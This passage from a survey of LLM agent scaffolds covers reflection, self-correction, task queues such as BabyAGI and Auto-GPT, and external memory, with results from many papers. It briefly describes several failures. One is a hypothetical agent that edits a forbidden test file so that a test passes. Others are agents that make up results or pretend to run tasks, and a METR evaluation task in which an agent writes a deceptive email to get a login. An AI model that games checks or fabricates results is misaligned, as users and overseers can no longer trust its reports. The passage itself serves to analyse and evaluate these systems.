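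Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke some programs that had worked. Without reflection, the tests and the compiler caught errors, but the agent did not use this information in its repairs. If the eight-point loss from reflection and the zero gain from tests had simply added up, the combination would have scored 52%. It scored 16 points more. Reflection seems to have helped when the agent had evidence of errors to interpret, and to have done harm when it had none.

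However, the experiment used only 50 problems, so the eight-point difference amounts to four problems and could easily have arisen by chance. Without the tests, the agent also could no longer submit early, so it had to keep rewriting. The drop to 52% may therefore be due more to compulsory rewriting than to reflecting without information. An agent that reflected once and then decided whether to edit might have done better.

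### Correct answers between attempts

In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the reported gains from self-correction depended on information that a user would not normally have. In several earlier experiments, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA, the scaffold compared each answer with the official one and asked for another attempt only if it was wrong. Huang and colleagues repeated such experiments with and without the official answers, on datasets including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions).

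| Model and test | First answer (%) | Reviewed, official answers used (%) | Reviewed once, no official answers (%) | Reviewed twice, no official answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
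| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Simple arithmetic explains the pattern. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after the review is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

The review therefore helps only if f/b is greater than p/(1 − p). GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so to gain from review it had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it broke right ones. When the scaffold uses the official answers to select only wrong answers for review, b is zero and accuracy cannot fall, however poor the model's criticism is.

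The wording of the request explains part of the drop in accuracy. One prompt instructed the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. With a neutral request to verify the answer, GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question out of 200. But none of the three wordings that Huang and colleagues tried on this model raised its score.

Huang and colleagues found a different fault in one of the Self-Refine experiments, in which a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The requirement to use all of them was clear in the request for criticism but not in the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues included the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with the 67% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after self-correction. Adding self-correction to the better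 prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

The objection clearly applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA experiments, where the official answer determined which questions the agent tried again. Extra attempts alone did not produce the gain, because the agents without notes also retried their failures and solved none of them. In a further comparison, giving the agent its previous transcript helped, and adding a written reflection raised the score by another eight points. So the notes contributed to the gain, but only when the official answer was used to decide what to retry. The objection is much weaker for ALFWorld, where the scaffold used a rule about repeated actions, and for the programming problems, where it used the model's own tests.

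### Trying again without reflecting

Reflexion also calls the model more times than a single attempt does, and a model whose output varies may succeed on a second try by chance. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested this on HumanEval with two simple programs. The first, retry, sent GPT-4 the same prompt up to five times, stopping when its code passed the example tests in the problem description. The second, warming, did the same but raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the five attempts to make the answers vary more.

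| Method (GPT-4, April 2024 version) | Accuracy (%) | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| Retry | 92.0 | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 | $2.45 |

Each figure is an average of five runs. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Reflexion did even worse, scoring 80.2%, compared with 86.5% for one attempt and 90.6% for warming. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that researchers had attributed gains to reflection and planning without comparing them with the gains from plain repetition.

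However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the written note. The retry program used example tests supplied with each problem, while Reflexion used tests the model had written, and a bad test that fails correct code can make the agent rewrite it. The retry program also had up to five attempts, whereas Kapoor and colleagues left Reflexion at its original limit of two iterations. HumanEval had also become easy by then, which left little room for any method to improve. Kapoor and colleagues say that reflection may still help on harder work such as SWE-bench, a set of real faults in code repositories.

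Huang and colleagues had made a similar point about debate between copies of a model. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds, produced nine answers in total, and reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

### Tests and tools as feedback

None of this rules out reflection on information from outside the model. Huang and colleagues recommend it, pointing to earlier work in which models corrected code after seeing the results of running it, or checked answers with search engines and calculators. Unlike a request to look again, an error message gives the model information it did not have when it wrote its first answer.

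The agent repairing the date function in the repository example is in this position. After a failed repair, the test output still shows that the program rejects 29 February 2024, and a note could record that changing the month check made no difference. The agent then has a reason to look elsewhere on its next attempt. In a plain retry, it would see the same error message but might well change the month check again.

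The agent also learns only about what its evaluator checks. Suppose the user forbids edits to the test file, but the evaluator only checks whether the failing test now passes. An agent that edits the file to make the test pass will be accepted, and the scaffold won't prompt it to reflect. To catch this, the evaluator would also need to check for changes to the test file. Reflection can therefore help an agent respect a constraint only if something first detects the violation. Anthropic later used a separate evaluator agent for checking.

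### Training a model to correct itself

The 2023 results concern models that nobody had trained specifically to revise their answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to train this ability. They started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems on its first attempt. When they asked it to check its answers and rewrite them if necessary, accuracy fell to 41.4%. The model had corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

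Training on examples of successful corrections did little, and the best version gained 1.8 points on the second attempt. Some of the trained models learned to leave their first answer almost unchanged. Others learned to correct the mistakes in the training examples, which came from an earlier version, but not their own new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts also failed. A model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it, so the reward doesn't favour learning to correct.

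Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, training rewards a correct second answer but penalises any change in how the model writes its first one:

maximise E[ r(y₂) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

Here r(y₂) is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. KL measures how far the model's probabilities for first answers differ from the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for this difference. The model can then improve its reward only by doing something different on the second attempt.

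The second stage trains both attempts together and adds a bonus of α(r(y₂) − r(y₁)) to the reward for the second. The second attempt's reward is then 1 + α for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, and −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. This gives a wrong answer followed by a right one a higher total reward than two right answers, so the bonus could in principle encourage deliberate mistakes on the first attempt, but in practice first answers improved.

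After this training the model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second, with no outside feedback in between. The second attempt improved mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where it did so fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. In programming, Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, scored 12.2 points higher on its second attempt than on its first.

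SCoRe is good evidence that the limit in Huang and colleagues' title is not permanent. But on the mathematics problems it scored only 2.6 points higher than a model trained only to give one good answer, which reached 61.8%, and it had to generate a second answer to do so. Kumar and colleagues also compared ways of using 32 solutions per problem. Combining a vote with one round of correction raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 for a vote alone. They trained only one round of correction, so later rounds may be less useful.

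SCoRe used outside feedback only during training, when a checker compared every answer with the official one. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did the same with agents. During training, a second model repaired failed attempts using feedback such as test results, and the agent then learned from the repaired attempts that passed. At run time the agent worked alone. On ALFWorld, training a Llama 2 model on its own successful attempts raised its success rate from 8.9% to 37.3%, and including the repaired ones added another 14.1 points. On HotpotQA, a larger Llama 2 model went from 20.0% to 27.6%, and the repaired attempts added only two more points.

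The critic can also be trained. In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) collected pairs of reflections and trained a model to prefer those that followed a failure and preceded a success. This rewards reflections for being useful rather than plausible, although some of the successes would have happened without the reflection.

### Reflection in reasoning models

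Reasoning models often write "Wait" and go back over their work without prompting from a scaffold. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Another language model marked each point where a solution reached a possible final answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of the marks in a sample. Kang and colleagues counted the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

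More than 90% of these reflections left the answer as it was. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. Text after the first possible answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is. It includes every case in which the first answer was already right, where a review can at best confirm the answer. The definition also excludes any mistake the model noticed before it reached a possible answer. In a long calculation, most of the useful correction may happen before that point.

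Kang and colleagues then asked why training on long, reflective solutions improves models. They cut correct solutions off at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth, and fine-tuned two small models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Training on solutions with six possible answers raised scores by 4.05 points compared with training on solutions with one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The extra text evidently taught the models something about solving problems, but very little about correcting wrong answers.

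*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) follows a small DeepSeek model through problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. The experimenters stopped the reasoning about every thousand tokens, made the model answer 100 times from that point, and recorded how often it was right. The success rate generally rose during solutions that ended correctly, with occasional reversals, and stayed low during those that failed. Reasoning can therefore make gradual progress that a count of changed answers would miss. However, a solution that ends correctly is bound to finish with a high success rate, so the rise alone does not prove that the reflections caused it.

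*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models correct themselves more than other models do, but that self-correction is not among the behaviours most closely associated with right answers. This is a correlation, and models may correct themselves more on difficult problems, which they are likely to fail anyway. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures of reflection on an open-ended task, so the doubts extend beyond mathematics. For reasoning models, frequent self-criticism in a transcript is therefore poor evidence that the model checked its answer effectively.

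### Trained reflection in agents

Agents have more to reflect on than a model solving a mathematics problem, because their tools fail and their users object. In *Agent-Reflex* (October 2026), Dong, Yang and colleagues trained an agent to respond to such events during a task instead of waiting for the attempt to end. They logged 177,700 results from tool calls, of which 24,510 were errors, and sorted the errors into eight kinds. They then built 557 simulated services, inserted errors of these kinds, and had nine language models attempt tasks in them. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and extracted 1,170 recovery rules.

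To make a training example, the scaffold rewinds a failed attempt to just before its first mistake and adds the relevant rule to the context. The model continues from there, and a checker keeps the continuation only if it completes the task. The scaffold then deletes the rule from the stored example, so the model has to learn to recover without it. For other examples, the scaffold restarts the task from the beginning or inserts a correction from a simulated user.

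A final round of reinforcement learning mixes clean and faulty environments. For each token the model wrote, it also calculates the probability twice, once with the rule in the context and once without it, and favours the tokens that the rule makes more likely.

Dong and colleagues compared the result with a prompted version of Reflexion on the same model, Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. The first column shows the average score over five sets of tasks that require tools, and the second shows scores from tests with faulty tools and disruptive users.

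| Agent (Qwen3-8B) | Tool use | Faulty tools and users |
|---|---|---|
| No added method | 40.2 | 12.3 |
| Reflexion | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Agent-World (trained in many environments) | 53.6 | not given |
| NoisyAgent (trained with errors) | 43.4 | 25.9 |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 29.1 |

Prompted reflection raised scores slightly on average but lowered them on some test sets. On VitaBench, one of the five sets, it lowered the score from 11.4 to 6.8, while Agent-Reflex reached 17.5. This agrees with the earlier finding that weak models gain little from being asked to criticise themselves.

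The lead of almost 14 points over Reflexion overstates what training in reflection adds, because Agent-Reflex also had extensive general practice with tools. Agent-World, which had such practice without the recovery rules, is a fairer comparison and trails Agent-Reflex by five points. On the tests with faults, NoisyAgent trails it by about three. Removing the training examples that resume just before a mistake lowered Agent-Reflex's score by a similar amount, from 45.9 to 41.3 on one of the two tests with faults. This was a larger drop than removing any other part of the training caused.

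This kind of training replaces only part of what Reflexion's notes did. It can teach a model to read an error message and try another tool in any scaffold, but it can't teach facts that arise during the work, such as that the lamp is on desk 1 or that an earlier repair to the month check failed. An agent that has to start again still needs a scaffold to store those facts and put them back in its context.

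## Task lists that the agent writes for itself (from 2023)

In a reason-act-observe loop, the plan exists only as thoughts scattered through the transcript. BabyAGI, which Yohei Nakajima released in March 2023, put the plan in a task queue, a list of pending tasks that the scaffold keeps and the model rewrites after every step. Nakajima was a venture capitalist, not a professional programmer, and the script had only 105 lines of code. According to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run a whole company by itself. A friend came up with the name, which alludes to artificial general intelligence, although the program did not have it.

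### How BabyAGI works

LangChain, an open-source library for linking calls to language models, soon had its own version. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* gives the code and the prompts. In outline, the algorithm is:

```
task_list = ["Make a todo list"]
repeat without end:
    task = remove the first item from task_list
    result = model(objective, names of up to 5 earlier tasks, task)
    store result under the name of the task
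    new_tasks = model(objective, result, task, task_list)
    task_list = task_list + new_tasks
    task_list = model(objective, task_list)      # put in order
    if the user set a limit and this pass reaches it:
        stop
```

In each pass, the agent calls the model once to carry out a task, once to propose new tasks and once to put the list in order. The table shows what each of the main lines of LangChain's code does.

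| Line of code | What it does | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| `while True:` | Starts another pass after each task | Continued activity |
| `self.vectorstore.add_texts(...)` | Saves the result | Carried-over state |
| `self.get_next_task(...)` | Has the model propose tasks | The plan |
| `self.prioritize_tasks(...)` | Has the model reorder the list | Changes to the plan |
| `self.task_list.popleft()` | Takes the first task off the list | The next step |
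| `objective = inputs["objective"]` | Reads the user's objective once | The goal |

The program never changes the objective and pastes it into all three prompts. Every call starts with a fresh context, so a long transcript can't crowd the objective out. But the code doesn't compare new tasks with the objective, so keeping them relevant depends on the model.

Suppose a version of BabyAGI that can run commands receives the request from the repository example as its objective, including the ban on editing the test file. Its first three passes might go like this:

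| Pass | Task | Result | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a todo list | An outline in four steps | Run the test; read the faulty function; correct the function; rerun the test |
| 2 | Run the test | parse_date rejects 29 February 2024 | Read parse_date; correct its leap-year handling; correct the function; check other February dates; rerun the test |
| 3 | Read parse_date | The leap-year condition is reversed | Reverse the condition; correct the leap-year handling; correct the function; check other February dates; check other date functions; rerun the test |

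After nine calls to the model, the agent has found the fault but not started the repair, which the ReAct agent made on its third call. Three of the six remaining tasks describe the same repair, and the ordering prompt instructs the model not to remove any tasks. All nine prompts included the ban on editing the test file, but the program would still have added "update the test for leap years" to the list if the model had proposed it.

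The program stores each result in a database that can be searched by similarity of meaning, but the next execution prompt contains only the names of earlier tasks. When the model has to reverse the condition, it no longer has the code it read one pass earlier. The call that proposes new tasks does receive the latest result, but a finding reaches later steps only if the model writes it into the name of a new task.

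### Why the list kept growing

LangChain's guide includes a real run of three passes, with the objective of writing a weather report for San Francisco. The list grew from one task to five and then to nine. If a list has L tasks and the model proposes k new ones, its length after the pass is

L′ = L − 1 + k

In this run, k was five on each of the first two passes. At that rate, the list would have held 41 tasks after ten passes. The task of analysing the data and creating the report moved from third place to eighth, and the run reached its limit of three passes without producing a report.

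This version had no tools, so the model also made up its data. It gave the day's temperature range as 55 to 68 degrees on the second pass and 60 to 70 on the third. The guide describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks", and Kahn reports that Nakajima's original did not carry out its responses either.

Much of the task list's growth comes from the prompts. The creation prompt, used after each result, instructs the model to create new tasks but doesn't include the possibility that there are none left to add. It also instructs the model to avoid overlap with unfinished tasks, but it includes only the latest finished task, so the model can easily propose work it has already done.

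The program also doesn't test whether it has met the objective. The Python version stops only when it reaches its limit on passes, and without a limit it would keep looping even with an empty list. According to LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the guide to the JavaScript version, that version also stops when the list is empty. An empty list means only that the model has proposed no more tasks, so the objective may still be unmet.

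### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. It has no task queue, though people often mentioned it together with BabyAGI, which does. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the model's required reply format. Every reply contains a thought, the reasoning for it, a plan as a short bulleted list, a self-criticism, a summary for the user and one command. LangChain's version then calls the model again with the goals, the message history and the stored memory.

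Auto-GPT is therefore close to ReAct, with a plan and a criticism added to every step. The model can drop or rewrite part of its plan in any reply. In BabyAGI the program takes the next task from the list, whereas in Auto-GPT the model's command determines what happens next, even if that command doesn't follow the plan.

*AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) also includes a "task_complete" command that shuts the program down, but the model controls when that happens. Users could approve each command or switch on a continuous mode, which might run forever according to the project's own instructions. Each call cost money, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, considered accidental bills the most immediate risk.

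### How well these agents worked

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested Auto-GPT on the first 50 shopping requests in WebShop and on 134 household games in ALFWorld. They kept the scaffold the same and changed the model. The prompts contained one to three examples of how to use the tools, but no complete solved games.

| Model in Auto-GPT | WebShop, bought something (%) | WebShop, met every requirement (%) | ALFWorld, completion rate (%) | ALFWorld, success rate (%) |
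|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68 | 24 | 58.2 | 48.5 |
| Claude | 96 | 14 | 79.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86 | 12 | 86.6 | 7.5 |
| Vicuna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vicuna, an open model, scored zero on WebShop because it could not produce replies in the required format. GPT-4 won more than six times as many household games as GPT-3.5. All the models had the same loop, memory and slots for a plan and a criticism, so these parts were of little use without a capable model.

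Yang and colleagues conclude that Auto-GPT with GPT-4 outperforms agents trained by imitation. Its lead is clear on ALFWorld, where the trained agent won 30.6% of games. On WebShop, where the trained agent succeeded in 22.7% of cases, the lead is less than two percentage points. ReAct had averaged 57% on ALFWorld with an older model, but its prompts included complete solved games, so its result is hard to compare with Auto-GPT's.

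The agents were also bad at recognising when they had finished, even though every reply included self-criticism. GPT-4 bought something for 34 of the 50 requests, but only 12 of the purchases met every requirement. For ALFWorld, Yang and colleagues also report precision, the share of completed games that the agent had solved, at 62.8% for GPT-4 and 7.8% for GPT-3.5. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of games if "completed" means that the agent declared itself finished. On that reading, GPT-4 declared 78 games finished and had solved 49 of them, and it solved another 16 without declaring them finished. GPT-3.5 declared 116 games finished and had solved nine of them.

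Better suggestions could improve the agent's choices. When Yang and colleagues added five suggested commands from the trained shopping agent to each prompt, GPT-4's success rate on WebShop rose from 24% to 32%. A random suggestion lowered GPT-3.5's success rate from 12% to 6%. These changes amount to only four and three requests, respectively, so they are weak evidence.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set more open-ended tasks. They wanted to know how close agents were to acquiring resources and copying themselves. They worked at ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude that were similar to Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which they did not test. Three of the four could delegate a subtask to a new instance of the model, which started with an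 empty context.

The four agents attempted 12 tasks each, and nine of the 48 attempts succeeded. All four found a password in a folder of files, and some made a phone call through an online service or looked up a fact on Wikipedia. None completed any of the eight hardest tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and finding two recent recruits at a company. The agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but when something went wrong, they blamed the wrong cause, made up a result or repeated a failing command. For one agent, more than half of the failures ended in a repetitive loop.

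In one run, the agent lost information when it divided up its task. It had to use a deceptive email to obtain the Harvard login of a student who had agreed to take part. It delegated the background research to a new instance without mentioning Harvard, and that instance researched a different person with the same name. The agent then based its email on the wrong person's interests. A task queue has the same weakness, because a later call may receive only the task's name.

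The model also mattered. Two of the agents had nearly the same scaffold, but one used a pre-release version of GPT-4 and the other used the released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless. The released version completed a few more tasks. But it also had a larger context window, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference.

### Planning first, then acting

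Nakajima's later program, BabyCatAGI, avoids an endless task list by writing the list once. According to its entry in E2B's directory, the model creates the tasks in a single call, and the program then works through them. Each task names the earlier ones whose results it needs. This fixes a flaw in BabyAGI, which passed on the names of tasks without their results. The program ends by combining the results into a summary report.

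Such designs are known as plan-then-execute. They need fewer model calls, about 11 for ten tasks (one to plan and ten to act), compared with 30 in BabyAGI. The run also has a definite end. But finishing the list doesn't mean the agent has met the objective, and the model writes the plan when it knows least about the problem. In the repository example, the plan might be to run the test, correct the function and run the test again. If the test still fails, a strict plan-then-execute agent has no tasks left. To continue, the agent must be able to revise its plan, and it needs a rule for when to do so.

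*M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule. Before the agent acts, one model call writes a list of milestones, drawing on those from similar tasks that succeeded earlier, and another adds practical advice, partly from past failures. A third model call, the actor, then chooses actions one at a time. If the actor gets stuck or issues an invalid action, a further call produces a hint that gives the current state, the current milestone, what is still missing and a corrected action. After a success, the system removes unnecessary milestones and stores the rest for future tasks.

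Coding agents have adopted a looser arrangement. In Codex, the list that the model keeps with the "update_plan" tool does not control the loop, so the agent can stop with items still on it. The plan is just text that the model writes for itself and can rewrite whenever a test result makes it out of date. It is more like Auto-GPT's plan field than BabyAGI's queue, but the model doesn't have to fill it in at every step.

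Nakajima also abandoned the task queue. The new BabyAGI stores functions in a database and has the model write more when it needs them. The project's later README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, credits the original with introducing "task planning as a method for developing autonomous agents" and marks it as archived in September 2024.

### Whether a written plan still helps

M-Plan's results seem at first to favour written plans. Liu and colleagues compared M-Plan with three other systems on Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. Two of the systems, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, reuse lessons from earlier tasks. The third, HiPlan, combines milestones with a hint at each step. PDDL is a set of puzzles named after a formal language for planning problems.

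| System (Qwen3-32B) | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | PDDL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 69.4 | 26.8 | 23.9 |
| G-Memory | 85.0 | 46.8 | 25.6 |
| HiPlan | 94.3 | 39.5 | 22.2 |
| M-Plan | 99.3 | 56.5 | 52.8 |

M-Plan did best on all three, and its success rate on PDDL was more than double that of any other system. HiPlan also had milestones, but it did worse than G-Memory on WebShop and both memory systems on PDDL, so a plan alone is not enough. M-Plan differs from the others in its memory, advice and conditional hints as well as its milestones, so comparing whole systems cannot measure what the milestones contribute.

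Liu and colleagues also found in early trials that the milestones were usually correct even when the agent failed, and that most failures came from not following them. If that holds more widely, improving an already good plan will do little to help an agent that doesn't follow it. Kinniment and colleagues had described a similar pattern in 2023, in which plausible plans broke down at the first serious setback.

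Verma and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a plan. They moved all the thoughts in their ALFWorld examples to the start, and three of the four models did better. But this compares planning in advance with planning at every step, so it doesn't measure whether having a plan is better than having none. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024.

Current reasoning models already work out what to do before each action, so a separate task list may repeat that reasoning. The list also takes up tokens, and an outdated item could lead the agent to repeat a repair it has already tried. Some ablations from 2026 found that prompting the agent to plan lowered scores, though Anthropic has had success with a separate planning agent. The effect probably depends on the model, as it does when a scaffold deletes old reasoning.

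The case for a written list is stronger when the model can no longer see its earlier reasoning. An agent that has corrected the leap-year condition but not yet rerun the test may lose both facts if the scaffold cuts the transcript short. A list with one item ticked off preserves them in a few words. Coding agents that run for hours keep feature lists and progress files for this reason. The list then works as memory, so it has to be stored where the scaffold won't discard it along with the transcript.

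## Memory stored outside the prompt (from 2023)

External memory is text that a scaffold keeps outside the context, for example in a file or a database, and copies into a later call when the agent needs it. Agents needed it in 2023 because context windows were small. The first release of GPT-4 held only about 8,000 tokens. Stored text is of little use if it never returns to the context, as often happened with BabyAGI's results. The scaffold or the model therefore has to choose what to bring back. Three systems from 2023 made this choice in different ways.

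### Scoring memories

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated town with 25 characters, all controlled by GPT-3.5. For each character, the scaffold records everything it does or perceives in a list called the memory stream. An entry contains a sentence, the time of its creation and the time of its last retrieval. The full stream is too long for the prompt, and a summary of it produced bland answers. The scaffold therefore scores every entry against the current situation and includes the highest-scoring ones that fit:

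score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the entry. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the scaffold creates the entry. The prompt includes brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as a 10. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between the embedding of the entry, u, and that of the current situation, v, which is u·v / (|u||v|). An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

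The scaffold rescales each measure so that the lowest entry gets 0 and the highest gets 1, using (x − min) / (max − min). Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1.

Suppose the coding agent from the repository example used this rule and had three memories when it was about to correct the leap-year condition. The importance and relevance figures are invented.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled values | Score |
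|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parse_date rejects 29 February 2024 | 2 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.99 + 0.63 + 1 | 2.61 |
| The folder contains 14 files | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 + 0 + 0.14 | 1.14 |
| The user forbids edits to the test file | 100 | 9 | 0.2 | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for only two memories, the ban on editing the test file is left out, even though it has the highest importance. This is partly because of rescaling. Recency takes about 138 hours to fall by half, so it never drops below 0.79 over two game days, but rescaling stretches even a small difference over the full range. The ban would still rank last if the agent had retrieved it three hours ago. Relevance doesn't help either, because a constraint may not resemble the step that would break it. Standing constraints are safer in a part of the prompt that the scaffold always sends, which is where BabyAGI put its objective.

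The memory stream also contains the model's conclusions. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold shows the model the latest 100 entries and asks for three questions that those entries could answer. The scaffold then retrieves entries for each question, and the model writes insights that cite them. These insights, which Park and colleagues call reflections, go into the stream as new entries. When the researchers asked one character, Klaus, whom he would like to spend an hour with, the model without reflections chose the neighbour Klaus met most often, while the model with reflections chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

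Plans go into the stream too. Without one, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one.

### What memory added to the simulation

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two game days and then removed parts of the memory from the prompts. A hundred people ranked the answers by believability. The ratings below are calculated from these rankings with a method similar to chess ratings, so higher is better.

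| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full memory | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans, no reflections | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| Human crowd workers playing the character | 22.95 |
| No stored memories | 21.21 |

Raw observations added the most, 4.4 points. Reflections added three points and plans 1.2, although the figures might have been different if the researchers had removed the parts in another order. The ratings apply only to interview answers. Every version had access to memories from the same two days, during which the characters had run on the full system. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare.

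Du (2026) writes in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that removing reflection made the characters in this experiment degenerate into repetitive behaviour within 48 simulated hours. The original experiment cannot show this, because Park and colleagues never ran the town without reflection.

The characters' behavior in the town shows more about the link between memory and action. One character, Isabella, started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party, and 12 others heard about it. Five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said in interviews that they had other commitments. The other four had the invitation in their memory streams and expressed interest, but had made no plan to go.

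Retrieval could also fail. When asked about a party, a character called Tom said he was not sure there was one, but that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. The scaffold had retrieved his memory of planning the discussion but not his memory of the party itself.

### Storing working code

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, stored programs instead of sentences. Voyager plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program to carry it out and repairs the program when it fails. If the program works, the scaffold saves it as a skill:

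```
skills = empty library
repeat:
    task = model(state, completed and failed tasks)
    examples = the 5 skills closest in meaning to the task
    repeat at most 4 times:
        program = model(task, examples, last program, errors, critique)
        run program in the game
        success, critique = checker(task, state)
        if success:
            save program under a description of what it does
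            go on to the next task
```

The checker is a separate call to GPT-4. A new program can call older ones, so a skill for fighting zombies can reuse the skill for making a stone sword. The library grows without any change to the model's weights.

Wang and colleagues measured how many rounds of prompting each system needed to make its first tool of each kind. They ran each system three times, with a limit of 160 rounds. They adapted Auto-GPT for the game themselves.

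| System | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without the library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run in three) |

Voyager's skill library made almost no difference for the simplest tools and may have made some for the iron ones, though results varied a lot between runs. The small effect on the simplest tools makes sense, because an agent has few skills to reuse at the start. Without the library, Voyager tended to stop finding new items late in a run.

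The complete Voyager took 6 rounds to obtain wooden tools, compared with 7 without its skill library and 92 for Auto-GPT. Du writes that Voyager was 15.3 times slower without the library, but that factor comes from the comparison with Auto-GPT.

When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order, Voyager discovered 93% fewer items. Removing the checker reduced the number of items by 73%. The checker also controls which programs enter the library, so without it the agent could not tell which ones were worth saving.

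Wang and colleagues then moved the library to a new world, with an empty inventory and four tasks that Voyager had not seen. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 attempts and took 26 to 36 rounds on average. Auto-GPT failed every time on its own but succeeded in four of 12 attempts with Voyager's library.

Voyager and Auto-GPT both used GPT-4, so Voyager's stored programs must have helped Auto-GPT. But Voyager did far better without the library than Auto-GPT did with it, so most of Voyager's advantage came from the rest of its scaffold.

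### Letting the model manage its context

In Generative Agents and Voyager, fixed rules determine when to search the store. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) leaves more of this decision to the model. Its design is based on operating systems, which let a computer run programs larger than its main memory by moving data to and from the disk.

MemGPT's context has three parts. The system instructions never change. A fixed-size block called the working context holds important facts, which the model can rewrite. The third part is a queue of recent messages, which begins with a summary of older ones. MemGPT also keeps two databases outside the context, one containing every past message and the other any text that the model chooses to save. The model searches both with function calls.

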